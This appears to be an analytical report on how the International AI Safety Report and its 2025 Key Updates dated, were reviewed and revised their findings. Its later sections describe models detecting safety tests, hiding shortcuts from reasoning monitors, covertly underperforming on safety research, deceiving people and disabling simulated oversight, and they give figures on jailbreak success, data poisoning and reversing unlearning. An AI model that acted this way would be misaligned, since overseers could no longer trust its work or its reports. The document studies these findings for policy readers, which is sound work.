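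In all, 57 of the 100 reviews showed a sign. The median time before one appeared was 5.5 years after publication, but the spread was wide:

| Time of first sign | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Already there at publication | 7% |
| Within 1 year of publication | 15% |
| Within 2 years of publication | 23% |

Reviews of heart and circulatory treatments went out of date 2.7 times as fast as the rest. Reviews whose original studies disagreed went out of date about twice as fast, which suggests that a report on AI may also date quickly, since studies of AI often disagree. The study's main weakness is that the researchers judged whether reviews needed updating without consulting specialists in each treatment, who might have dismissed some of the signs that a review was out of date or spotted others.

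The 7% are the medical equivalent of the o3 results. Such cases can occur because medical reviews take a long time to publish. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* (Beller, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examined 300 randomly selected reviews published in leading clinical journals between 2009 and 2011. The median time from the last search for studies to publication was 8.0 months, and about one review in ten took more than 18. Other journals may well be slower. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* found a median of 20 months at a publisher of social policy reviews.

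An L of 1.8 months is short next to these, but long relative to the speed of the field. Eight months is about an eighth of the 5.5 years that a typical medical conclusion lasted, while 1.8 months is about two-fifths of the time the AI time horizon took to double. The comparison is rough, because a horizon can double without overturning any conclusion. A proper comparison would need the same kind of study for AI, one that lists the findings in a full report and dates the first evidence that would change each of them.

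Readers can work out a report's age if they know its cut-off date. Beller and colleagues found that 90% of the medical reviews gave the date of the last search somewhere in the text, but only 47% gave it in the abstract, the part that most people read. They recommended that every abstract include the date. The first full AI report gave the exact day of its cut-off, but the 2026 edition gave only the month.

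## How the report has been corrected between editions

Bengio gives the exact cut-off date of the first full report in the two-page note he added at the front. OpenAI announced its o3 results on 20 December 2024, about two weeks after that date, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, nine days before the report came out.

Unlike the improvised note, the two Key Updates that autumn were planned. Bengio and his team used both the note and the updates to publish newer evidence alongside chapters that had started to go out of date, rather than to correct mistakes.

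### The Chair's note on o3 and R1

Bengio wrote that o3 beat many, but not all, human experts on some tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, it performed at a level that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

Bengio took these results as evidence that AI might keep advancing quickly or even speed up. The results came from inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power to work on each problem. This generally makes a model more expensive to use, and high prices could have limited the technique's effect. Bengio mentioned R1 in a single sentence, as an example of researchers succeeding in bringing the cost down.

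He then listed the risks that o3 might affect: cyberattacks, biological attacks, job losses, loss of control and energy use. He asked people to read the report's risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities" since the writers finished. He added that o3 might also help defenders, and that nobody yet had evidence of its real-world effects. The available information could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

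Bengio gave no revised assessment for any of the five risks, which left the hardest part, judging how each risk had changed, to the reader. An official who turned to the chapter on cyberattacks had to assume that AI systems were now better at programming than the chapter described, then guess how much that would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The chapter's writers could have made a far better guess, but they would have had less than six weeks to make it, with little more than a company's test results to go on.

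Bengio didn't explain why he signed the note alone, but the timing is probably the main reason. OpenAI announced o3 five days before Christmas, after the writing period had ended. The report's 96 contributors, by their own account, still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", and getting them to agree on what o3 meant could have taken weeks. Bengio didn't need their agreement, because the 2024 rules gave him the final say over the content.

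Bengio's signature also showed that the note was his own opinion. He wrote about what he had expected, whereas the report, according to its disclaimer, does not represent the views of the Chair or any other contributor.

### What happened to the o3 scores

Bengio illustrated the note with a chart of model scores on several tests, including ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days.

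When ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024, it scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize measured the released model at 41% on the low setting and 53% on the medium one. FrontierMath scores fell proportionally more. OpenAI had announced about 25% in December, but Epoch AI, which runs that test, measured the released model at about 10%.

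OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released version of o3 was a different model from the earlier one, used less computing power and had been tuned for everyday use. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own FrontierMath run. Scores on some other tests changed little. For example, OpenAI's own figure for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering problems, fell from 71.7% to 69.1%.

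Bengio had partly anticipated this. Under the chart, he pointed out that o3 had benefited from extra computing power and better "scaffolding", the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. He also warned in the note that these were early results from an unreleased model.

In October 2025, Bengio and his colleagues published their own figures for the year's progress, in the First Key Update, its press release and an article for the newsletter Transformer. They left out the scores that OpenAI had announced for o3:

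| Test | o3 as announced, December 2024 | Best models around the start of 2025 | Best models by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | About 25% | About 10% | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | About 75% | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | About 40% | Over 70% |

By these later figures, the best models did not match the scores OpenAI had announced for o3 on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified until some time between the summer and October 2025, and they were still slightly behind on GPQA Diamond. Part of the difference comes from who ran the tests and with what software, so the figures don't show that o3's abilities were ten months away. But an official who took the December scores as a description of what people could use in January would have been badly misled.

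Bengio was right about the direction of progress, but the figures he had to rely on for the note's chart were too high. In the Transformer article, he and his colleagues wrote that reasoning models, which rely on inference scaling, had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to "background infrastructure" in nine months. It would have been safer for the note to describe the trend and leave out the scores until someone outside OpenAI had tested the model that customers would get.

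### How the Key Updates were planned

The foreword and highlights of *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cover most of the risks on Bengio's list. They include biological risks, cyber security, jobs and the difficulty of overseeing AI systems, which is close to loss of control, but not energy use. A team of specialists had worked out what the new capabilities meant for each of these risks, whereas readers of the January note had to do this themselves.

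The stated reason for the new format was that a yearly report is too slow. Bengio described the first update as "a bridge" to the next full report in PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Another reason, which he, Clare and Prunkl gave in Transformer, is that people get used to new capabilities so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving. This is a good argument for measuring against a fixed starting point, as both updates do by describing what changed since January 2025.

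The foreword to the first update says that it focuses on areas with "especially significant changes", but doesn't define what counts as significant. Jobs are an odd choice by that standard, since the team found that overall employment and wages had changed little. Telling worried ministers about the lack of change can be useful, but the team seems to have chosen topics partly by how much policymakers ask about them. The introduction mentions "risk areas that have received attention from policymakers".

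The second update came out 41 days after the first. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) presented risk management as the natural next subject, because recent advances in capability had led companies to adopt stronger safeguards. The first update had covered capabilities and risks, so the two together follow the plan of a full report.

Neither introduction mentions bias, the environment, privacy or copyright, the topics that Bengio dropped from the 2026 report. He may already have settled on the narrower scope when the introductions were written, since planning for that report ended in July.

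Each update is roughly a tenth as long as the January 2025 report, with the second slightly longer than the first. Both open with a page of highlights that an official could read in a few minutes, whereas the January report had a ten-page executive summary. Longer sections start with a box of key information.

The second update was the most recent assessment of safeguards for only ten weeks, until the full report replaced it on 3 February 2026. The first update had almost four months before the full report came out. The second update also appeared just days before the full report's cut-off, so the full report's evidence on safeguards can't have been much newer. Earlier publication would have helped the second update more than the first.

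### The writers

Largely the same people wrote the two updates and the 2026 full report. The full report's two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers all worked on both updates. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who led the January 2025 report, worked on both updates, which list each of them as "Interim Lead 2026".

The other writers varied with each update's subject. The first update included Nicole Wheeler, who works on biosecurity, and Sam Manning, who studies AI and jobs. Neither worked on the second, which added Stephen Casper, the leader of the full report's section on technical safeguards, and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. Besides Bengio, 20 people wrote one or both updates. Eighteen of them also helped write the 2026 report, and the other two, Privitera and Mindermann, advised on it.

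Using the same team saved time, because a writer who had surveyed the research on cyberattacks for the update did not have to start again for the full report. But agreement between an update and the full report is weak evidence that either is right, since the same people had usually read the same studies and reached the same view twice.

### The reviewers

The updates had far fewer named reviewers than the full report that followed:

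| Listed in the document | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers besides the Chair | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Senior Advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Individual commenters | 5 | 3 | 71 |
| Civil society organisations | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Companies | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The first update thanks Jean-Stanislas Denain, Marius Hobbhahn, José Hernández-Orallo, Vera Liao and Ray Perrault for their comments, and the second thanks Markus Anderljung, Tobin South and Leo Schwinn. All eight are also among the 71 informal reviewers whom Bengio thanked in the 2026 report, so the team may have asked people who were already reading sections of that report.

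Some of the reviewers had ties to the project. South helped write the January 2025 report. Hobbhahn ran Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people evaluating them, and Charlotte Stix, who helped write the first update, worked there too. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where people who know a subject well enough to review it quickly often know the writers. They hardly matter among 71 reviewers but could matter among three or five.

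The Expert Advisory Panel took part in both updates, and each says that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The list of contributors in the January 2025 report did not include this statement. "Technical feedback" could mean anything from a line-by-line review to a short email. The January 2025 report named every panel member, while the updates only link to a web page with the names. In *First key update to the AI Safety Report*, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) announced that its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, had contributed to the first update as Germany's nominee.

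The updates' lists of reviewers may be incomplete. On its page *First key update* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits four Australian organisations as civil society and industry contributors: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. The update's own acknowledgements include none of them. The department's *Second key update* (2025) page uses the same wording, and the 2026 full report lists all four organisations as reviewers. The department last revised both pages in June 2026, so it probably copied the names from its material on the full report. If it didn't, some outside organisations saw the updates without being credited.

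Both pages also list Liming Zhu, of the national science agency CSIRO, as Australia's representative on the panel. The seat was still vacant in July 2025, so if he took part in the first update, he had at most three months to work on it.

The second update contains a small mistake. The caption to a chart of attacks on AI models gives the models' release dates as April 2024 to July 2025, but the chart includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The mistake doesn't affect the argument. Another reviewer might have caught it, though similar mistakes also appear in heavily reviewed documents.

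### How the team released them

The Office of the Chair issued a press release for each update on the day of publication that listed contacts at Mila and at the UK government department responsible for technology. The Transformer article came out on the same day as the first update. Australia's industry department dates its page on each update to the day of release, so its officials probably had advance notice.

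The First Key Update was only a tenth as long as the full report, but its figure for the best-known coding test was already out of date when it was published. The update reported that the best models completed over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The press release added in brackets that the figure had risen to over 70% "just since the Update text was finalized". Anyone who downloaded the update without seeing the press release got the old number. The gap was smaller than the one Bengio had faced in January, and the new score didn't affect any conclusion.

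The team described the updates less carefully than it wrote them. In its press releases for both updates, the second of which AAP carried, the team said that the report "involves more than 100 international experts". That is true of the full report, but the count is about 80 people for the first update and 73 for the second. These totals include the Chair, the writers, the Senior Advisers, the named commenters and a panel of 33, and assume that every adviser and panel member took part. A hurried journalist could easily have thought the larger number referred to the update.

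The Transformer article has a similar problem. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best systems answered about 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, up from about 5% "at the beginning of this year". In the update, the 5% score is for models released in early 2024, so the article makes the improvement look about twice as fast.

Governments also added their own interpretations, which is easier to do when a scientific document is short and topical. The Australian department's page on the first update says that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, but then adds its own conclusion that the update "points to the need for more work on governing the use of AI".

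### Opinions of the format

Independent assessments of the Key Updates are hard to find, because most of the published comment comes from people connected with the report. DFKI's *Second key update to the AI Safety Report*, for example, gives the same reason for the format as the report's team does. In the Transformer article, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the update maintained the report's "high standards, expert input, and backing" of governments. The claim about government backing is fair, since the same panel commented on both the updates and the full reports. The claim about expert input has less support, because the updates named only a few outside commenters and listed no companies or civil society organisations.

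Before anyone had proposed Key Updates, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) made an argument for speed that indirectly supports them. It recommended that a separate international body, led mainly by independent scientists, assess the risks of advanced AI every year, because the subject needed a quicker and more technical process than the UN could offer. A yearly report was considered fast in 2024, but by October 2025 the people writing the International AI Safety Report thought it too slow.

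The format also has an obvious weakness, which the comments from insiders don't address. Readers have to combine a full report with two updates to learn the current position on one topic. For cyberattacks, for instance, they need the chapter in the January 2025 report, the first update for newer evidence about attacks, and the second for newer evidence about safeguards. The 2026 full report made this easier for a while, because it begins with a page of key developments since January 2025 and each section describes what has changed. Its readers have little need for the 2025 updates.

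### Since February 2026

There is no sign of a Key Update to the February 2026 report as of 5 December 2026. When officials revised the two Australian pages in June, the pages still described the 2025 updates as the first and second "of 2 key updates". Ten months have passed since the February report, while the first Key Update came eight and a half months after the first full report.

Bengio has not used the older method, a Chair's note, either. The 2026 report's contents page lists none, although METR published a much longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 between the cut-off and publication. He may have thought this result less surprising than o3, since it continued a known trend.

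The team may never have promised to continue publishing Key Updates. Bengio's foreword to the 2026 report lists what is new in that edition and what has stayed the same, but doesn't mention them. The 2024 rules don't provide for them either, so nobody is obliged to produce one.

Bengio's other work may be part of the explanation. He also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). This work may have taken time away from the Key Updates, but this is a guess, and a shortage of money or staff would have the same effect.

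The UN report is the closest thing to a mid-year update in 2026, and Bengio warned of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" when it was released. But it is much broader than a Key Update. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including agriculture, human rights, culture, child safety, security and the economy. An official who wants to know whether the February report's section on cyberattacks is still accurate will probably find less detail in the UN report than in a direct update to the February report.

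The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that if the UN produced both a broad assessment and a narrower one on advanced AI, the narrower one could lose speed and focus. Governments have kept the two projects separate, as Carnegie recommended, but Bengio now helps lead both.

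## Which conclusions the Key Updates changed

The two Key Updates mostly refined the January 2025 report, though they replaced a few of its conclusions. The table follows eight findings from January 2025 to late 2026. In the last column, "revised" means an update replaced an earlier conclusion or figure, "confirmed" means it supported one, and "added" means the January report had nothing comparable. A dash means there is no comparable later figure.

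| Finding | January 2025 | Key Update, late 2025 | February 2026 | Late 2026 | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of progress | Larger training runs | Post-training and more computing at the time of use | Same as the update | Algorithmic progress | Revised |
| Humanity's Last Exam, best score | None | About 26% | Not in the main chart | 74.2%, with tools | Added |
| SWE-bench Verified, best score | 45% | Over 60% | In the main chart, with warnings | No longer a useful test | Revised |
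| Biological misuse | One company raises its risk rating | Three companies add safeguards | Same, with more evidence | – | Revised |
| Models that recognise tests | Modest progress in evading oversight | A few laboratory studies | More common | Models harder to monitor | Added |
| Employment | Effects uncertain | Little overall change | Little overall change, fewer junior jobs in some fields | US unemployment at 4.0% | Confirmed |
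| Companies with safety frameworks | Five at most | At least 12 | 12 | Six promise outside auditors | Revised |
| Attacks on safeguards | All defences have limits | About half succeed within ten attempts | Success rate "relatively high" | – | Confirmed, with a figure |

Some of these findings go out of date much faster than others. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam nearly tripled between August 2025 and November 2026, while the finding on overall employment has hardly changed in two years.

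### What drives progress

In January 2025, Bengio and his colleagues attributed recent progress mainly to scaling, which means training each new model with more computing power and more data. They estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year and the training data 2.5-fold. They also described inference scaling, the technique behind o3, as another possible path to progress.

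By October 2025, post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training, had gone from a possible path to progress to the main one. The First Key Update reported that many of the past year's biggest gains had come from it. In the most important method, the developer gives the model problems with known answers and rewards it for solving them. The model learns to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. In later use, extra computing power lets it write more steps or compare several solutions.

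This was a change of emphasis, since larger training runs still helped. The four models with the largest training runs all came out in 2025. Bengio and colleagues kept both points in the 2026 report.

The change matters to governments because a model can improve after its developer has tested it. In January 2025, Bengio's team cited a review of 16 ways to enhance a trained model. These methods generally used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, but improved the model about as much as five times more training would have. A rule that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power could miss much of that improvement.

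Later evidence mostly supports the update. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, a level that Bengio and colleagues thought the largest runs had already passed. But algorithmic progress also includes more efficient initial training, so Kaplan's account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from post-training.

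### Test scores

The test Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, after the first full report's cut-off. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set of questions. The First Key Update put the best models at about 26% in August. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

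The best models gave about one right answer for every three wrong ones in August 2025, and almost three right answers for every wrong one fifteen months later. That ratio improved about eightfold, although some of the gain may come from the tools that Claude Fable 5.2 could use.

The answer key is also unreliable. Bengio's team cited an analysis by the AI research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The test's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

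The 2026 full report leaves Humanity's Last Exam out of its main chart of scores and uses four other tests. But it keeps the broader conclusion that models do very well on expert-level exam questions.

The reports give inconsistent figures for SWE-bench Verified, a high-quality subset of SWE-bench. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report says the best system's score rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024, but the First Key Update gives the best score in late 2024 as only about 40%. The best score to date can't fall, so the two figures probably come from tests with different software around the models. Subtracting one report's figure from the other's would therefore give a slightly wrong measure of the year's progress.

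The update's own figure was over 60%, but Bengio's team gave good reasons to distrust it. One analysis found that models reproduced up to 35% of the text of the benchmark's problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests. This suggests the models had memorised some of the problems during training. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test designed to avoid this, the best model, without external tools, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

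Bengio and colleagues still included SWE-bench Verified in the main chart of the 2026 report, but warned that many developers don't track or disclose this kind of contamination. That same month, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts on its page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, a risk the update had warned about. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which the update had not warned about.

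Newer coding tests measure something different from SWE-bench. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, which can't be meaningfully compared with the old SWE-bench scores.

### Exams and real work

The First Key Update qualified its test scores by reporting that AI systems still did badly on realistic office work. The best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks at a simulated software firm and fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer-service simulation. On open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

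Bengio and colleagues kept this finding in the 2026 report and called it the "evaluation gap". Scores on realistic work have since risen quickly too. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% a year later. The gap has narrowed, but Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on most projects.

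The update and the full report use different success rates when they describe the length of coding tasks AI can complete, so a hurried reader of both could conclude that AI had got worse. The update gives the length of task that AI completes half the time, which was over two hours. The full report's opening page gives the length that AI completes "reliably", meaning 80% of the time, which was about half an hour.

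The other change concerns a hacking competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. According to the update, one AI system found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities, flaws the organisers created for the contest. The full report's executive summary describes them as vulnerabilities "present in real software". This wording makes the result sound more impressive, even though far more people reviewed the full report than the update.

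### Employment

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said that AI would probably displace workers, but that the scale and timing were uncertain. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. Early data showed little sign of disruption. Among US firms using AI, 27% said it had replaced some workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

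Nine months later, the First Key Update confirmed that jobs and wages had changed little overall. It added one study suggesting that employment might be falling for young workers in jobs where AI was most useful. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite several such studies, in which employment held steady or grew for older workers in the same occupations. They also cited national studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect on overall employment.

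Their conclusion still looks right at the end of 2026. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs may offset the layoffs in the national total, but they do little for a graphic designer without construction skills.

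Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it, so the number of layoffs attributed to AI is only a rough guide to how many it caused. The finding on overall employment is more reliable because it is based on national data.

AI adoption is changing much faster than employment. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of US workers using AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. An update on jobs could therefore be worthwhile even when the main conclusion hasn't changed, especially if it shows which groups are starting to lose out.

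### Biological weapons

The January 2025 report noted that one major AI company had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". By October, three companies had gone further and released models with extra safeguards:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and restrictions on uses related to weapons.
- OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.
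- Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after deciding that its technical knowledge was an early warning sign.

This was a substantive revision, because an official relying on the January report would not have known that the leading companies now considered the risk serious enough to change how they released their products. But the companies were responding largely to uncertainty. The update cited a study in which AI models beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. That result shows that the models have useful knowledge, but not that a novice could use it to build a weapon.

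Bengio and colleagues repeated the finding about the three companies in February 2026 and added better evidence on what novices can do. The most direct evidence comes from "uplift" studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but a newer one by Anthropic found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

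Researchers have to use substitute tasks because testing actual biological weapons work could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. For example, they may ask volunteers to culture harmless bacteria. Success is some evidence of danger, but a real attack would involve much harder procedures.

The three companies' safeguards also cover only part of the problem. The 2026 report cites a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. An official who read only the update's account of the three companies might have thought safeguards were more common across the industry than they were.

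### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is of little use if the AI model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. The executive summary of the January 2025 report mentioned modest progress towards AI systems that can evade human oversight. The First Key Update gave the subject its own section, but reported only that a small number of studies had found that models "may be able to" detect a test and change their behaviour, mostly in laboratory settings.

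Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that this had become more common and had made reliable testing before release harder. They showed reasoning that OpenAI's o3 wrote during tests. In one sample, o3 wrote that its tasks made no sense and might be a check on whether it would mark them complete without doing the work.

This is the clearest case of the full report going further than the update. The update was right to raise the subject early, but its cautious assessment was soon out of date.

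Developers can monitor a model partly by reading the steps it writes before answering. The Second Key Update warned that if a developer corrects a model for what it writes in those steps, the model may learn to hide the suspicious ones and still produce the unwanted result.

Google later found this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that mistakenly penalised a model for writing about shortcuts. The model discussed shortcuts much less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

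Other evidence from late 2026 supports this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The update's suggestion that written reasoning might offer "some monitoring opportunities" was reasonable in 2025, but developers can now rely less on that reasoning to monitor models.

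### Safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's plan for testing its most capable models and responding if they become dangerous. The Second Key Update reported that at least 12 companies had one and that over half of the frameworks had appeared in 2025. That leaves at most five from before 2025, so the figure Bengio's team was revising had more than doubled in under a year.

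The full report also gives a count of 12, but Bengio and colleagues counted companies that "published or updated" frameworks in 2025, which would include a company that only revised an old one. Both documents name the same 12 companies, so the number didn't grow between the two editions.

The count is a poor measure of safety because the frameworks vary so much. Under Meta's framework, the company should not release a model it rates as high risk, while Microsoft's framework calls for further review and mitigations at the same level. Most frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks, but only a minority deal with harms such as child sexual exploitation. The frameworks typically set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, unlike rules in aviation or nuclear power.

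Bengio's team cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

Bengio and colleagues noted in the 2026 report that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited. That may be changing, as Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. If they do, the auditors' findings will be more useful to the next full report than another count of frameworks.

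### How well safeguards resist attack

The January 2025 report said that all the technical methods for reducing risk had limitations. The Second Key Update quantified one of these limitations, the weakness of safeguards against "prompt injection" attacks, in which someone gives a model text designed to get around them. Skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time against major new models, though the rate had been falling slightly.

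"Half the time" sounds as if every second attack works, but the figure is for ten attempts together. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

This gives p ≈ 0.067, or about one attempt in 15. With 30 attempts, the attacker would have an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and some models are much harder to break than others. Even so, a safeguard that blocks 93% of attempts may not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

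The update also reported that other defences take little effort to defeat. Attackers can make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts by adding only about 250 harmful documents to its training data. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Removing the dangerous material before training seems to work better, though it is hard to find all of it in large datasets.

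Bengio and colleagues kept the chart of attacks in the 2026 report but dropped "about half" from the text, saying only that the success rate "remains relatively high". The vaguer wording will stay accurate for longer, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a safeguard. The update and the full report also rely on the same study and on rates that AI developers reported themselves, so the full report does not independently confirm the update.

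### Loss of control

"Loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In January 2025, Bengio's team reported a "broad consensus" that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. The 2026 executive summary also states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but it doesn't mention a consensus, and it adds that the systems are improving in relevant areas.

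Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons in the chapter. AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not reliably copy themselves to other computers, partly because they failed identity checks when trying to rent computing power. In experiments, models had deceived people and disabled simulated oversight, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

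Some of this evidence was already old. The report's chart on self-copying covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The claim about long tasks went out of date within weeks, when METR published a much longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6.

Events later in 2026 weakened the case further. In September, OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Two months later, OpenAI described a related problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task was presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when a matching task was presented as capabilities work. The model didn't say it was holding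 back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

Neither case was a loss of control in the report's sense. OpenAI could withhold one model and study the other, and a model that quietly does worse work is very different from one that nobody can shut down. A dangerous system would need to combine several abilities over a long period, and these cases don't show that any system can do this.

The February statement may still be true, but the reasons for it are much weaker. It is no longer safe to assume that systems usually get caught when a developer's own monitors miss the behaviour. A careful update would probably have said that current systems had not shown the full set of capabilities, but that tests were becoming less able to rule them out.

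### What a mid-2026 update would have had to change

If Bengio's team had published a Key Update at the end of July 2026, with the same 55 days between evidence cutoff and publication as the first full report, it would have covered evidence up to early June. The most urgent change would have been to the account of how long AI agents can work on their own. In the full report, the best systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so on tasks of about 12 hours. The update would also have had to revise the section on loss of control, which relies on agents failing at long tasks.

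An update would also have needed to replace SWE-bench Verified, or at least include a clear warning about it. But the conclusions on employment and on the main sources of progress could have stayed as they were, and repeating them at length would have wasted the reader's time.

But a July update would soon have needed correcting too. The full report lists tasks that most experts agree AI cannot do, including solving mathematical and scientific problems that require "novel insight". An update with evidence only to June would probably have left that item on the list. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a computer-checkable version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

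A July update would also have missed Google's finding about hidden shortcuts, OpenAI's study of covert underperformance and the latest score on Humanity's Last Exam, all of which appeared in October or November. It would still have been worth publishing to update the finding on long tasks, which had been out of date since February. Late November would have been a better time to cover the evidence on monitoring, but by then the next full report would have been close to its own cut-off if it followed the same calendar as the last.

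## What is lost when review is shortened

A Key Update is quick to produce partly because few people check it. Each group that reads a draft is best placed to notice a different kind of mistake, so the kinds of mistakes a shorter review is likely to miss depend on which groups are left out.

| Readers | Mistakes they are best placed to notice | Took part in the 2025 Key Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | Factual errors, missing studies | A few |
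| Senior Advisers | Overconfident wording, one-sided accounts of a debate | Yes |
| Expert Advisory Panel | National bias, evidence from too few countries | Yes |
| Companies | Errors about their own products | None listed |
| Civil society organisations | Commercial bias, neglected harms | None listed |
| Citation checkers and copy-editors | Wrong references, garbled sentences | Yes |

Both updates contain small mistakes that readers left out of the shorter review might have caught. The First Key Update calls one model "Claude 4 Opus" instead of Claude Opus 4, which anyone at Anthropic would have noticed. It also reports that only 5% of task-specific generative AI systems reach successful use in real organisations, without giving the size of the study or its definition of success. A reviewer from a sceptical company would probably have asked for both. Other passages are more careful. The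 one on coding, for example, describes both a study in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools and larger experiments in which developers completed 26% more tasks.

In the Second Key Update, the reference for China's AI Safety Governance Framework leads to a Californian law. For the contents of companies' safety frameworks, the update cites a METR pilot study on forecasting, which is probably the wrong METR document. These errors don't change any finding, but they make the findings harder to check. Someone whose job was to check the citations missed them, just as a far larger group of reviewers missed the full report's misleading description of the DARPA contest.

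Comparing the numbers of reviewers exaggerates the difference in review between the full report and the updates, because the updates are much shorter. The 2026 full report had 71 individual commenters for the 156 pages before its reference list, or about one for every two pages. The Second Key Update had three for 17 pages, or about one for every six.

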